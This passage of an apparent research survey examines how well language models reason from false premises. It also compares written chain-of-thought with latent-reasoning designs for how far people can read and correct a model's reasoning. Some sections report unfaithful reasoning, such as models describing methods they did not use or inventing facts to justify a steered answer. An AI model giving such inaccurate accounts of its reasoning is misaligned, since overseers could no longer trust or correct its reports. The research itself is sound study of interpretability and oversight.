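A store of corrections follows the same rule. Here, the store holds one fact and lasts for one question.

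The difficulty depends on which hop the premise changes. In "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?", it changes the first hop. The question names Paris, so the model can match it to the premise word for word and then look up the language of Spain as usual. In the Eiffel Tower question, the premise changes the second hop, and the question doesn't name Paris. As Yamin and colleagues point out, the model has to complete the first hop before it can identify the premise as relevant.

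When a model writes out its reasoning, the word "Paris" appears in the text alongside the premise. A model that answers silently must, in one forward pass, identify Paris, use a later layer to retrieve Italy from the premise, and suppress the stored answer, France. If it identifies Paris late, as silent models often do with a bridge entity, it may have few layers left for the remaining steps. This is an inference from the studies of unedited models, which didn't test suppositions.

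A model can also easily get the Eiffel Tower question right just by repeating the country in the prompt, "Italy". To catch this, a test must also include irrelevant suppositions, such as "If New York were located in Canada", after which the model should still place the Eiffel Tower in France.

### Four kinds of premise

Yamin and colleagues tested commercial models on cause and effect. If a model has stored the fact that event $Y_1$ causes $Y_2$, and the prompt tells it to assume that $X_0$ causes $Y_1$, it should conclude that $X_0$ causes $Y_2$. The questions involved one or two hops and had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%.

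The researchers prompted GPT-4o either to answer immediately or to think step by step. They also fine-tuned it on 160 examples with written explanations, and tested GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. The table gives approximate accuracy for each kind of premise.

| Premise | Example | GPT-4o (both prompts) and GPT-5 Thinking | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
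| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | 90% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly better |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, with GPT-5 near 100% | Better than GPT-4o with either prompt |

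When the premise contradicted a stored fact, the models' answers shifted between the two. Yamin and colleagues think the second row shows a milder form of the same conflict, since a model probably has a weak prior against rain making children eat vegetables.

These results confirm that silent reasoning fails on contradictory premises, which is half of premise 5. GPT-4o scored near chance when it answered immediately, but it also scored near chance with written steps, as did GPT-5 Thinking. If silent models failed because they lost the supposition between hops, written steps should have helped, since a model can copy the supposition into its first line. The supposition also stayed in the prompt the whole time.

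### Whether the questions have agreed answers

A score near 50% could also mean that the answer key is unreliable. There is some reason to suspect this because the prompts include an instruction to assume that one event causes another, but no statement that the old effects have stopped. For example, if excessive rain makes deserts expand, cacti may have more room. But the rain also still waters the ground, and cacti rot in wet soil, so a careful reader could defend either answer.

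A language model generated the events, including effects meant to be the opposite of the real ones, such as cancer leading to a longer life. Yamin and colleagues don't report that anyone checked the resulting questions. Such checks proved essential in *MemoReason* (2026), where Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft questions and answers about short documents, and human annotators had to intervene in almost half of them. *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, allows a third answer, "conditional", because some counterfactual questions don't contain enough information for a yes or a no.

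How much this matters depends on what models do with the disputed questions. Suppose that a share $q$ of the contradictory questions have no agreed answer and that a model gets all the others right. If it matches the key on half of the disputed ones, its accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{q}{2},$$

so a score of 55% would require 90% of the questions to be faulty. If it consistently prefers the reading that the key rejects, its accuracy is $1 - q$, and 45% would be enough. Every question used the same template, so faults on that scale are possible. Fine-tuning doesn't settle the matter. It raised accuracy much less on contradictory premises than on new information, which is what one would expect if the override is hard to learn, but also if the key is inconsistent.

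The comparison between silent and written reasoning is also a little uneven, because only the prompt for an immediate answer invited GPT-4o to extrapolate beyond the given context. Still, a faulty answer key would affect both conditions, so the experiment remains poor evidence that written steps solve the problem.

### Small transformers trained from scratch

Developers train commercial models to stick to the facts, which may make the models less likely to accept a false premise. To remove that influence, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They extended the set-up from Boshi Wang and colleagues' 2024 study of grokking, where a model starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.

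The facts form a randomly generated network in which every entity and relation is a single token with no other meaning. An atomic fact, $(e_i, r_j, e_k)$, links two entities directly. An inferred fact, $(e_i, r_j, r_k, e_l)$, links two entities through an unnamed bridge entity. Training covers all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, and continues until the model can work out inferred facts it was not trained on. By then it has learned to combine two stored facts without writing out the intermediate step.

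The researchers then fine-tuned this model on suppositions. Each example gave a false atomic fact followed by a two-hop question. They used only a fifth of the entities as starting points, because fine-tuning usually covers much less ground than the original training. The training and test questions fell equally into three groups:

- **First hop:** the premise changes the first hop, as in the question about the language of Paris.
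- **Second hop:** the premise changes the second hop, as in the Eiffel Tower question.
- **Irrelevant:** the premise has no bearing on the question, as when it moves New York.

The model first learned to repeat the entity in the premise. This shortcut scores well on the second-hop group, where that entity is always the answer. With more training, the model learned to combine the premise with facts from its weights, but it never did well on the irrelevant group, where it needed to ignore the premise, even though a third of its training examples were of that kind.

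Because fine-tuning can make a model forget what it knew, Yamin and colleagues ran a control in which they fine-tuned the same model to write out both hops of ordinary factual questions. It quickly reached 100% accuracy, so the change of format was not the problem. But no run had the model both write out its steps and accept a false premise, which would have shown directly whether writing "Paris" makes the second-hop override easier.

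When the researchers instead mixed suppositions into the original training, accuracy on even the worst of the three groups approached 100%, and it rose faster when a special token marked each supposition. Consistent with this, *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that language models struggle with questions based on suppositions because their training data covers almost only factual ones. So a model can reason silently from false premises, at least in a small artificial world, if it trains on them early enough. Yamin and colleagues caution that such training can harm performance on factual questions.

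The small models also erred by following the premise too readily, whereas the commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, had most trouble when a premise contradicted what they had stored. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the commercial models' training in factual accuracy. If they are right, models fall back on stored facts partly because of how developers train them, and reasoning silently has less to do with it.

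### Written reasoning in newer tests

Getting a model to override a single stored fact has become fairly easy. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which researchers replaced the correct answers in passages with wrong ones, and seven models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) told eight newer models to answer only from a document that contained a false answer, and they did so between 95% and 99% of the time. But these questions need only one step, and the model can copy the answer from the text.

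Accuracy gaps reappear when a model has to reason from a false statement. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on logic problems and told them to rely on the premises, whether or not they were true. All the models wrote out their reasoning. They averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted. The prompt contained everything they needed, so the test measures how well models override stored knowledge when they don't have to retrieve any facts from memory.

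Adding steps made little difference to the gap, though it should have widened it if the models had been losing track of the premises. Negation had a large effect. The gap was small for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" but exceeded 30 points for some that involved negated statements. Joishy and colleagues suggest that models fail to suppress what they believe. Their remedy, making the model state whether the conclusion is believable before it starts to reason, cut the gap to 7 points, compared with 14 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Written text helped here because the model identified the conflict first.

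Some models reason almost as well when logic conflicts with common sense. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models short arguments such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid although its conclusion is false. On average, accuracy was 10.8 points lower when logic and common sense disagreed, but the strongest models lost less than 2 points and the worst lost 46.9. Prompting for written steps had no consistent effect across models.

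Strong models still struggle with harder material. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) used fictional names to rewrite whole chains of facts in a set of documents, and kept the original questions. The models were told to use only the documents and didn't need to recall anything from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact answer 59.1% of the time with the true documents and 50.9% with the rewritten ones.

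Tighidet and colleagues examined whether fictional names lower accuracy simply because they are unfamiliar. They replaced different proportions of the names and numbers in their documents. Accuracy fell as the proportion rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Documents that mixed real and invented facts were harder than entirely invented ones, which suggests that conflict with stored knowledge lowers accuracy in addition to any effect of unfamiliarity. A supposition about Paris also mixes real and invented facts.

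These results give less support to the idea that models fall back on the stored fact. When the nine models failed a reasoning question about a fully invented document, they gave the answer from the original, true document only 1% to 3% of the time. Familiarity was affecting their reasoning in some way other than plain recall. These rates may understate recall in the Paris case, though, because a document with no real names offers few cues to the original facts.

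Tighidet and colleagues also compared two versions of an open model, OLMo-3 7B, one trained to reason in writing and one not. The reasoning version scored 15.0 points higher on questions about true documents and 12.6 points higher on questions about invented ones, so the gap between true and invented documents grew by 2.4 points. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did not close its gap either, which was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

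Longer reasoning might entrench a stored belief. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how GPT-OSS 20B, when it reasoned for longer about factual questions, recalled or made up details that supported its first guess and became more confident in it. Those questions did not ask the model to suppose anything. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests whether models update their conclusions when new evidence contradicts them, found the reverse in one model, Qwen3-32B, whose bias towards its earlier conclusion largely disappeared when it used extended thinking.

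A model's written reasoning may not show why it accepted or rejected a false claim. Jeripity Venkata collected 71 cases in which a model accepted a false document under one instruction and rejected it under another. The two chains of reasoning were almost as similar (0.78) as chains that led to the same answer (0.82), while unrelated chains scored 0.14. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki, but accepted a document that called him a politician in one case and rejected it in the other. A person looking for the faulty step would find little to correct in either list. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

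No one seems to have published a rerun of Yamin and colleagues' test on 2026 models, but Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six recent models open-ended questions, such as how the world would differ if smartphones had never caught on. Earlier tests, including CRASS in 2022 and IfQA in 2023, mostly had short answers that researchers could mark right or wrong. The new questions have no single right answer, so GPT-5.4 scored whether each explanation followed from the premise. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100. Of its answers that scored below 60, 14.5% drifted from the premise, compared with 30% to 39% for the other five models. Unsupported causal links were a more common fault than drift in every model, so accepting the premise is no longer the main obstacle on questions like these.

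### Written and latent reasoners compared

Premise 5 needs a comparison between models that reason in writing and models trained to reason silently. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* comes closest. The researchers trained GPT-2 in four ways on the ProsQA puzzles, each of which has two possible answers. For 405 test questions, they changed a single rule so that the other answer became correct, and a search program confirmed the change. If $A$ is the original answer and $B$ the new one, their measure is

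$$\Pr\big(\hat y(x') = B \mid \hat y(x) = A\big),$$

where $\hat y(x)$ and $\hat y(x')$ are the model's answers to the original and the edited question. It therefore counts only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

The model with written steps followed the change 72.5% of the time and Coconut did so 16.6% of the time. CODI, at 3.8%, did little better than the model trained on answers alone, at 0.3%. Coconut was nevertheless the most accurate of the four on the original questions. In a control late in training, accuracy was 97% on edits that left the answer unchanged and 21% on edits that reversed it, so the errors were not caused by editing in itself.

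This is the best evidence that silent reasoning makes a model less responsive to a changed premise, and it suggests that the training is the cause. Postponing the stage at which Coconut's reasoning became fully latent also delayed the drop in responsiveness. Giving the latent steps their own training targets made the model more responsive in the later stages.

But ProsQA puts all its rules in the question, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can override a stored fact or retrieve one, both of which the Eiffel Tower question requires. A proper test would train one copy of a base model to reason in writing and another to reason in latent steps, then give both copies the three groups of questions that Yamin and colleagues used on their small transformers.

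Latent reasoners might not fall back on stored facts in such a test. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used Coconut to train Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. They first added to each question a passage full of information related to the right answer. The trained model was right nearly 100% of the time when the passage favoured the right answer, 13% of the time without a passage, and almost never when the passage favoured a wrong answer. A copy trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

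After the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, about 20% of the first model's errors followed the misleading passage. From the second round, which introduced latent steps, nearly all of its errors did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latent steps, but they didn't train a model on the same passages with written reasoning throughout, so the extra training alone could have caused the change. Either way, the model made the opposite mistake from the one premise 5 predicts. It had learned to rely on the prompt even when its stored knowledge was more accurate.

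## Designs that keep part of the reasoning readable

Many designs fall between a model that writes out every step and one that writes none, the two cases compared in the argument for a tradeoff. A model can write some steps and do the rest silently, switch between text and latent steps, or take latent steps that a person can decode. If such a design keeps most of the speed and most of the control, the tradeoff is a matter of degree.

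### Keeping some of the written steps

Stepwise internalisation removes the written reasoning steps gradually, so a developer can stop while some remain. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could not fully internalise 11-digit multiplication, but a version saved partway through training solved more than 70% of the problems at four times the speed of fully written reasoning. The model became faster but less accurate as it wrote fewer steps.

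The reasoning chains for shorter numbers grow in a regular pattern, so the chain for 11 digits should have about 370 tokens. If running time depends mainly on the number of tokens, a model that is four times as fast still writes about 75 tokens, a fifth of the full chain.

Which part of the working stays readable affects what a person can correct. The training deletes tokens from the front, so the end of the working survives. In the 12 × 34 example, a half-internalised model would work out 48 silently, write 360 and answer 408. If it wrote 350, a person could change this to 360 and let the model continue. If it wrote 360 and answered 406, they would know that either the hidden 48 or the addition was wrong, but not which.

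For correcting mistakes, results spaced along the chain would be more useful than the last steps. Mistakes tend to start in the middle of a chain, so the last steps often show only their consequences. If the model writes the result of every $k$th step, the first wrong result narrows the fault down to $k$ steps. A person would also want to see any step on which they might know better than the model, such as the one that gives Lena Hart's country.

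In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) present VITAL, a system that spreads written tokens along the reasoning chain. To prepare training examples, they use a small model to score how informative each token is. They keep the top fifth of the tokens in each step and replace each run of other tokens with one latent step. A small added network learns to decide, at each position, whether the model should write a token or take a latent step.

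The choice of tokens turned out to matter. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B on four sets of arithmetic problems.

| What the model writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full chain | 71.3% |
| Most informative fifth of each step | 65.4% |
| Random fifth | 64.1% |
| Least informative fifth | 62.1% |
| Nothing (Coconut) | 62.0% |

Writing the least informative tokens was hardly better than writing nothing. Numbers make up a larger share of VITAL's written tokens than of a full chain, which suits a person checking arithmetic. But the scoring model selects informative words, not steps that are likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a few visible tokens may make a model's behaviour less transparent than a full chain would.

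VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut when the researchers added random noise to the hidden states, which suggests that written tokens stop small errors from building up. But this doesn't show that editing a written number would change the answer to match. The latent steps before the edited number may still hold the old value, and later steps can draw on them as well as on the text.

### Switching between text and latent steps

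Lv, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Tokens*, propose DyLaR, which lets an ordinary model switch between text and latent steps without further training. At each step, it calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities $p_j$ for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution is low when one token is much more probable than the others. If $H$ is below 0.1, the model writes a token as usual. Otherwise it takes a latent step, in which its next input is a blend of the vectors for all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities and refined with information from the hidden state. With only two candidates, one must have a probability of at least about 98% before the model writes a token.

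Suppose a model working on 12 × 3 gives 30 a probability of 0.7 and 20 a probability of 0.3. The entropy is about 0.61, so DyLaR passes a blend of both numbers to the next step. To make the reasoning readable, Lv and colleagues print the most probable token at each latent step. A reader would therefore see 30 but not 20, which makes it harder to tell which step needs correcting. Having found the step, they could still easily replace the blend with a plain 30, because the model's weights are unchanged and it accepts ordinary text at any point.

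DyLaR's savings are modest. On four sets of knowledge questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 4.95 points over written reasoning and used 8.91% fewer tokens. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.82 points and used 17.52% fewer tokens. Lv and colleagues report that DyLaR's average inference time was about 5% longer than that of written reasoning. If that figure is for whole answers, DyLaR saves no time. If it is for single steps, DyLaR saves at most about 13% of the time, with Llama.

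In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Switch, a system in which the model learns when to move between visible text and latent reasoning. The model uses one special token to enter latent mode and another to leave it. The researchers first train it to put these markers around stretches of text where the next token is uncertain, then gradually replace the text between the markers with latent steps. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct use of the markers. The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B, with the average number of visible tokens in brackets.

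| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 80.6% (2,079) | 88.6% (1,819) |
| Switch | 79.3% (1,721) | 89.2% (1,608) |
| Coconut | 46.6% (9.6) | 76.1% (9.8) |
| Stepwise internalisation | 24.8% (9.6) | 60.4% (9.5) |
| Answers only | 11.3% (14) | 28.4% (12) |

Switch is nearly as accurate as a model that writes out its reasoning because it still writes most of its own. It uses 17% fewer visible tokens on MATH-500 and 12% fewer on GSM8K, while Coconut uses over 99% fewer but loses far more accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised Switch's score on MATH-500 from 66.7% to 79.3%. The model with written steps had no such training, so the comparison somewhat favours Switch.

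The markers help with correction because they show where the text has a gap. A developer can also make the model skip the latent steps and continue in text. On problems that Switch had solved with latent steps, 81% of the answers were still correct when it skipped them.

The latent steps' contribution is less clear. Replacing their vectors with zeros cut accuracy on the same problems from 100% to 33%, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the steps perform computation specific to the problem. But random vectors of the same size cut it only to 90.5%. If the answer depended on the particular numbers in those vectors, random ones should have lowered accuracy much more. The zeros may have lowered it mainly because they are unlike the model's normal inputs.

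DyLaR and Switch both tend to hide the stretches where the model is uncertain. This makes sense for exploring several possibilities at once, but a person looking for mistakes would want to see those stretches. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) does the opposite for agents, which are models that act over many turns. Its agent uses latent reasoning for routine decisions and writes out its reasoning on harder turns. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) also keeps both modes, but reports that the latent steps can be read as "pseudo-text" that fits the surrounding reasoning. As with DyLaR's printed tokens, this fit does not show that the decoded words drive the answer.

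### Writing the reasoning out afterwards

A model that can reason both silently and in writing could answer silently and write out its reasoning only when asked. Deng and colleagues suggest combining the two so that users can choose between speed and interpretability. In nine-digit multiplication, silent reasoning was 11 times as fast as written reasoning. A developer who had the model answer every problem silently, then redo one in ten in writing, would need about 19% of the time needed to write out the reasoning for every answer.

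Asking a model to redo its silent reasoning in writing may not restore control, because the second run may not show what happened in the first. Suppose a model silently works out 12 × 34, represents 12 × 4 as 46 instead of 48, and answers 406. When someone asks it to solve the problem again in writing, it writes 48 + 360 = 408. The person now knows that 406 was wrong and has a better answer. But the 46 appears nowhere in the text, so they don't know what went wrong or whether the same thing will happen with 12 × 35.

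If the model instead writes 46 + 360 = 406, the text might expose a fault that affects both runs. But if the model could see its earlier answer, it might have written 46 to justify that answer.

Rerunning a question with written reasoning is a useful check on the answer, but it does not show how the silent run reached its own answer, because the two runs share only the question and the weights. If a researcher changed a hidden 48 to 46 during the silent run, the change could not appear in the written one. Even a fault in the shared weights may affect only one of the runs. After an edit to Lena Hart's citizenship, a model might silently name the president of Portugal, but in the written run put "Japan" and then name the right head of state. The written reasoning would look sound and would not explain why the silent answer was wrong.

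A model's readable reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude does mental arithmetic along parallel paths, where one estimates the rough size of the result and another works out the last digits. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe can read a model's answer from its hidden states before the written reasoning begins. When researchers steered the hidden states towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measured how much each layer relies on the written chain and found that the reliance was often weak.

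*CausalFlip* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It compares the hidden states of models trained on questions about cause and effect, measured at the end of the question. The model that had internalised its reasoning had hidden states much like those of the model that reasons in writing, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.89 on three kinds of problem. Its similarity to a model trained without reasoning was below 0.14 on the two kinds for which both figures are available. If the internalised model works like the one that reasons in writing, a written run may be a fair guide to a silent one. But the model that reasons in writing has not yet written any steps at that point, so the comparison shows only that the two models start from similar states. The 46 in the example could still appear later.

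*LaTER* (2026) avoids a complete break between the runs by keeping the stored results of the model's latent steps. The model takes these steps first, then writes out a derivation that can draw on the results, so a fault in the latent steps can affect the text. But the text continues the reasoning and doesn't necessarily show what happened in the latent steps. Correcting a written line would also leave the latent results in place, and they could pull the answer back towards the old value.

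### Latent steps that the answer depends on

The systems so far keep control mainly by keeping text. *CALR* tries to make the latent steps themselves worth reading. It sets two requirements. The answer must depend on the latent steps, and the steps must contain valid reasoning about the problem at hand. If $x$ is the question and $z$ the latent steps, the first requirement is that removing the steps changes the model's probabilities for the answer:

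$$p(a \mid x, z) \neq p(a \mid x, \text{no latent steps}).$$

For the second, a fixed decoder that sees only $z$ must be able to write out a valid solution.

The paper tests whether two earlier systems, which both learn latent steps from pictures of written solutions, meet these requirements. RoT (Render-of-Thought) produces ordinary vectors, while DLR, the system introduced in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, chooses each step from a fixed set of codes. The researchers let each system reason about 300 GSM8K problems, then changed what it received just before it answered. The table shows each system's accuracy after each change.

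| Change | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 53% | 64.3% |
| Latent steps from another problem | 42% | 53% | 1.4% |
| The same latent steps for every problem | 43% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 1% | 52% | 1.7% |
| Latent steps removed | 1% | 51% | 0.8% |
| Question removed | 2% | 1% | 61.9% |

RoT needs latent steps of the usual kind, but it hardly matters which problem they come from. Accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.01 when the researchers removed the steps, but only to 0.42 when they substituted another problem's steps. The steps seem to work as a signal that it is time to answer. Experiments that only delete latent steps or set them to zero can't show this, and would instead suggest that the steps hold the reasoning.

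DLR has the opposite problem. The text decoded from its codes contained 53% of the arithmetic steps in the correct solutions, compared with 13% of the steps in solutions to other problems. A person could therefore read much of the relevant working, but editing it would not change the answer, because DLR bases its answer on the question, not on the codes.

CALR's training closes off both escapes. The researchers first encode pictures of written solutions as 32 vectors each and train a reader to recover the answer and the solution from those vectors, without seeing the question. They then freeze the reader and train the model to produce 32 vectors of its own from the question. If $s$ is the written solution, the training minimises

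$$\ell_{\text{reader}}(a \mid z) + \eta\, \ell_{\text{reader}}(s \mid z) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{decoder}}(s \mid z),$$

where each $\ell$ is high when the reader or decoder gives the right text a low probability, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The question $x$ appears in none of these terms, so the only way to lower the loss is to put the reasoning into $z$. The model learns to produce the vectors all at once, then in four blocks of eight, with each block building on the ones before.

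The last column of the table shows that CALR's answers depend on the content of its latent steps. When those steps were replaced with another problem's, CALR kept its original answer only 1.3% of the time, even though the original question was still in its input. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect in other models, where transplanting *written* reasoning changed 95% of answers.

On the full GSM8K test set, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 63.8% with CALR and 37.8% with RoT, each using 32 latent vectors. It scored 81.2% with written reasoning, which averaged 127 tokens, and 26.2% with no reasoning. CALR therefore keeps about two-thirds of the accuracy gain from written reasoning. On GSM-Hard, whose problems use larger numbers, it keeps only about a sixth of the gain, scoring 16.8% against 53.4% with written reasoning and 9.5% with no reasoning.

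Within CALR, making the steps more readable did not reduce accuracy. Removing the frozen reader and decoder from the last phase of training lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 56.3%. Training with SIM-CoT's decoder had also improved accuracy, but did not require the answer to depend on the steps.

CALR preserves more of the five operations than other latent reasoners do, though unevenly. People can read much of the reasoning, since the decoder recovered 74% of the arithmetic steps in the correct solutions, against 7% for other problems. Locating a fault is harder, because a missing step may mean that the model skipped it or that the decoder failed to recover it. The 74% also measures agreement with the right solution, so it does not show how faithfully the decoder translates a wrong one.

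Changing a block usually changes the answer as expected. When the researchers swapped in a block from a donor problem, CALR gave the expected new answer in 75% of cases in one set of problems and 80% in the other. But a person correcting a real mistake would also need a donor problem to take a block from.

CALR's training suggests a way round this. Its encoder already turns written solutions into latent vectors, so a person might be able to type a corrected line, encode it and insert it in place of the faulty block. This would be more direct than VERS's edits to a description. The frozen reader gave the right answer from encoded solutions 96.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for vectors the model produced itself. This result only partly supports the idea, because a complete written solution usually includes the answer, which the reader could copy. A better test would be to encode a single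 corrected line, such as 5 × 8 = 40, and check whether the model uses it in the remaining blocks.
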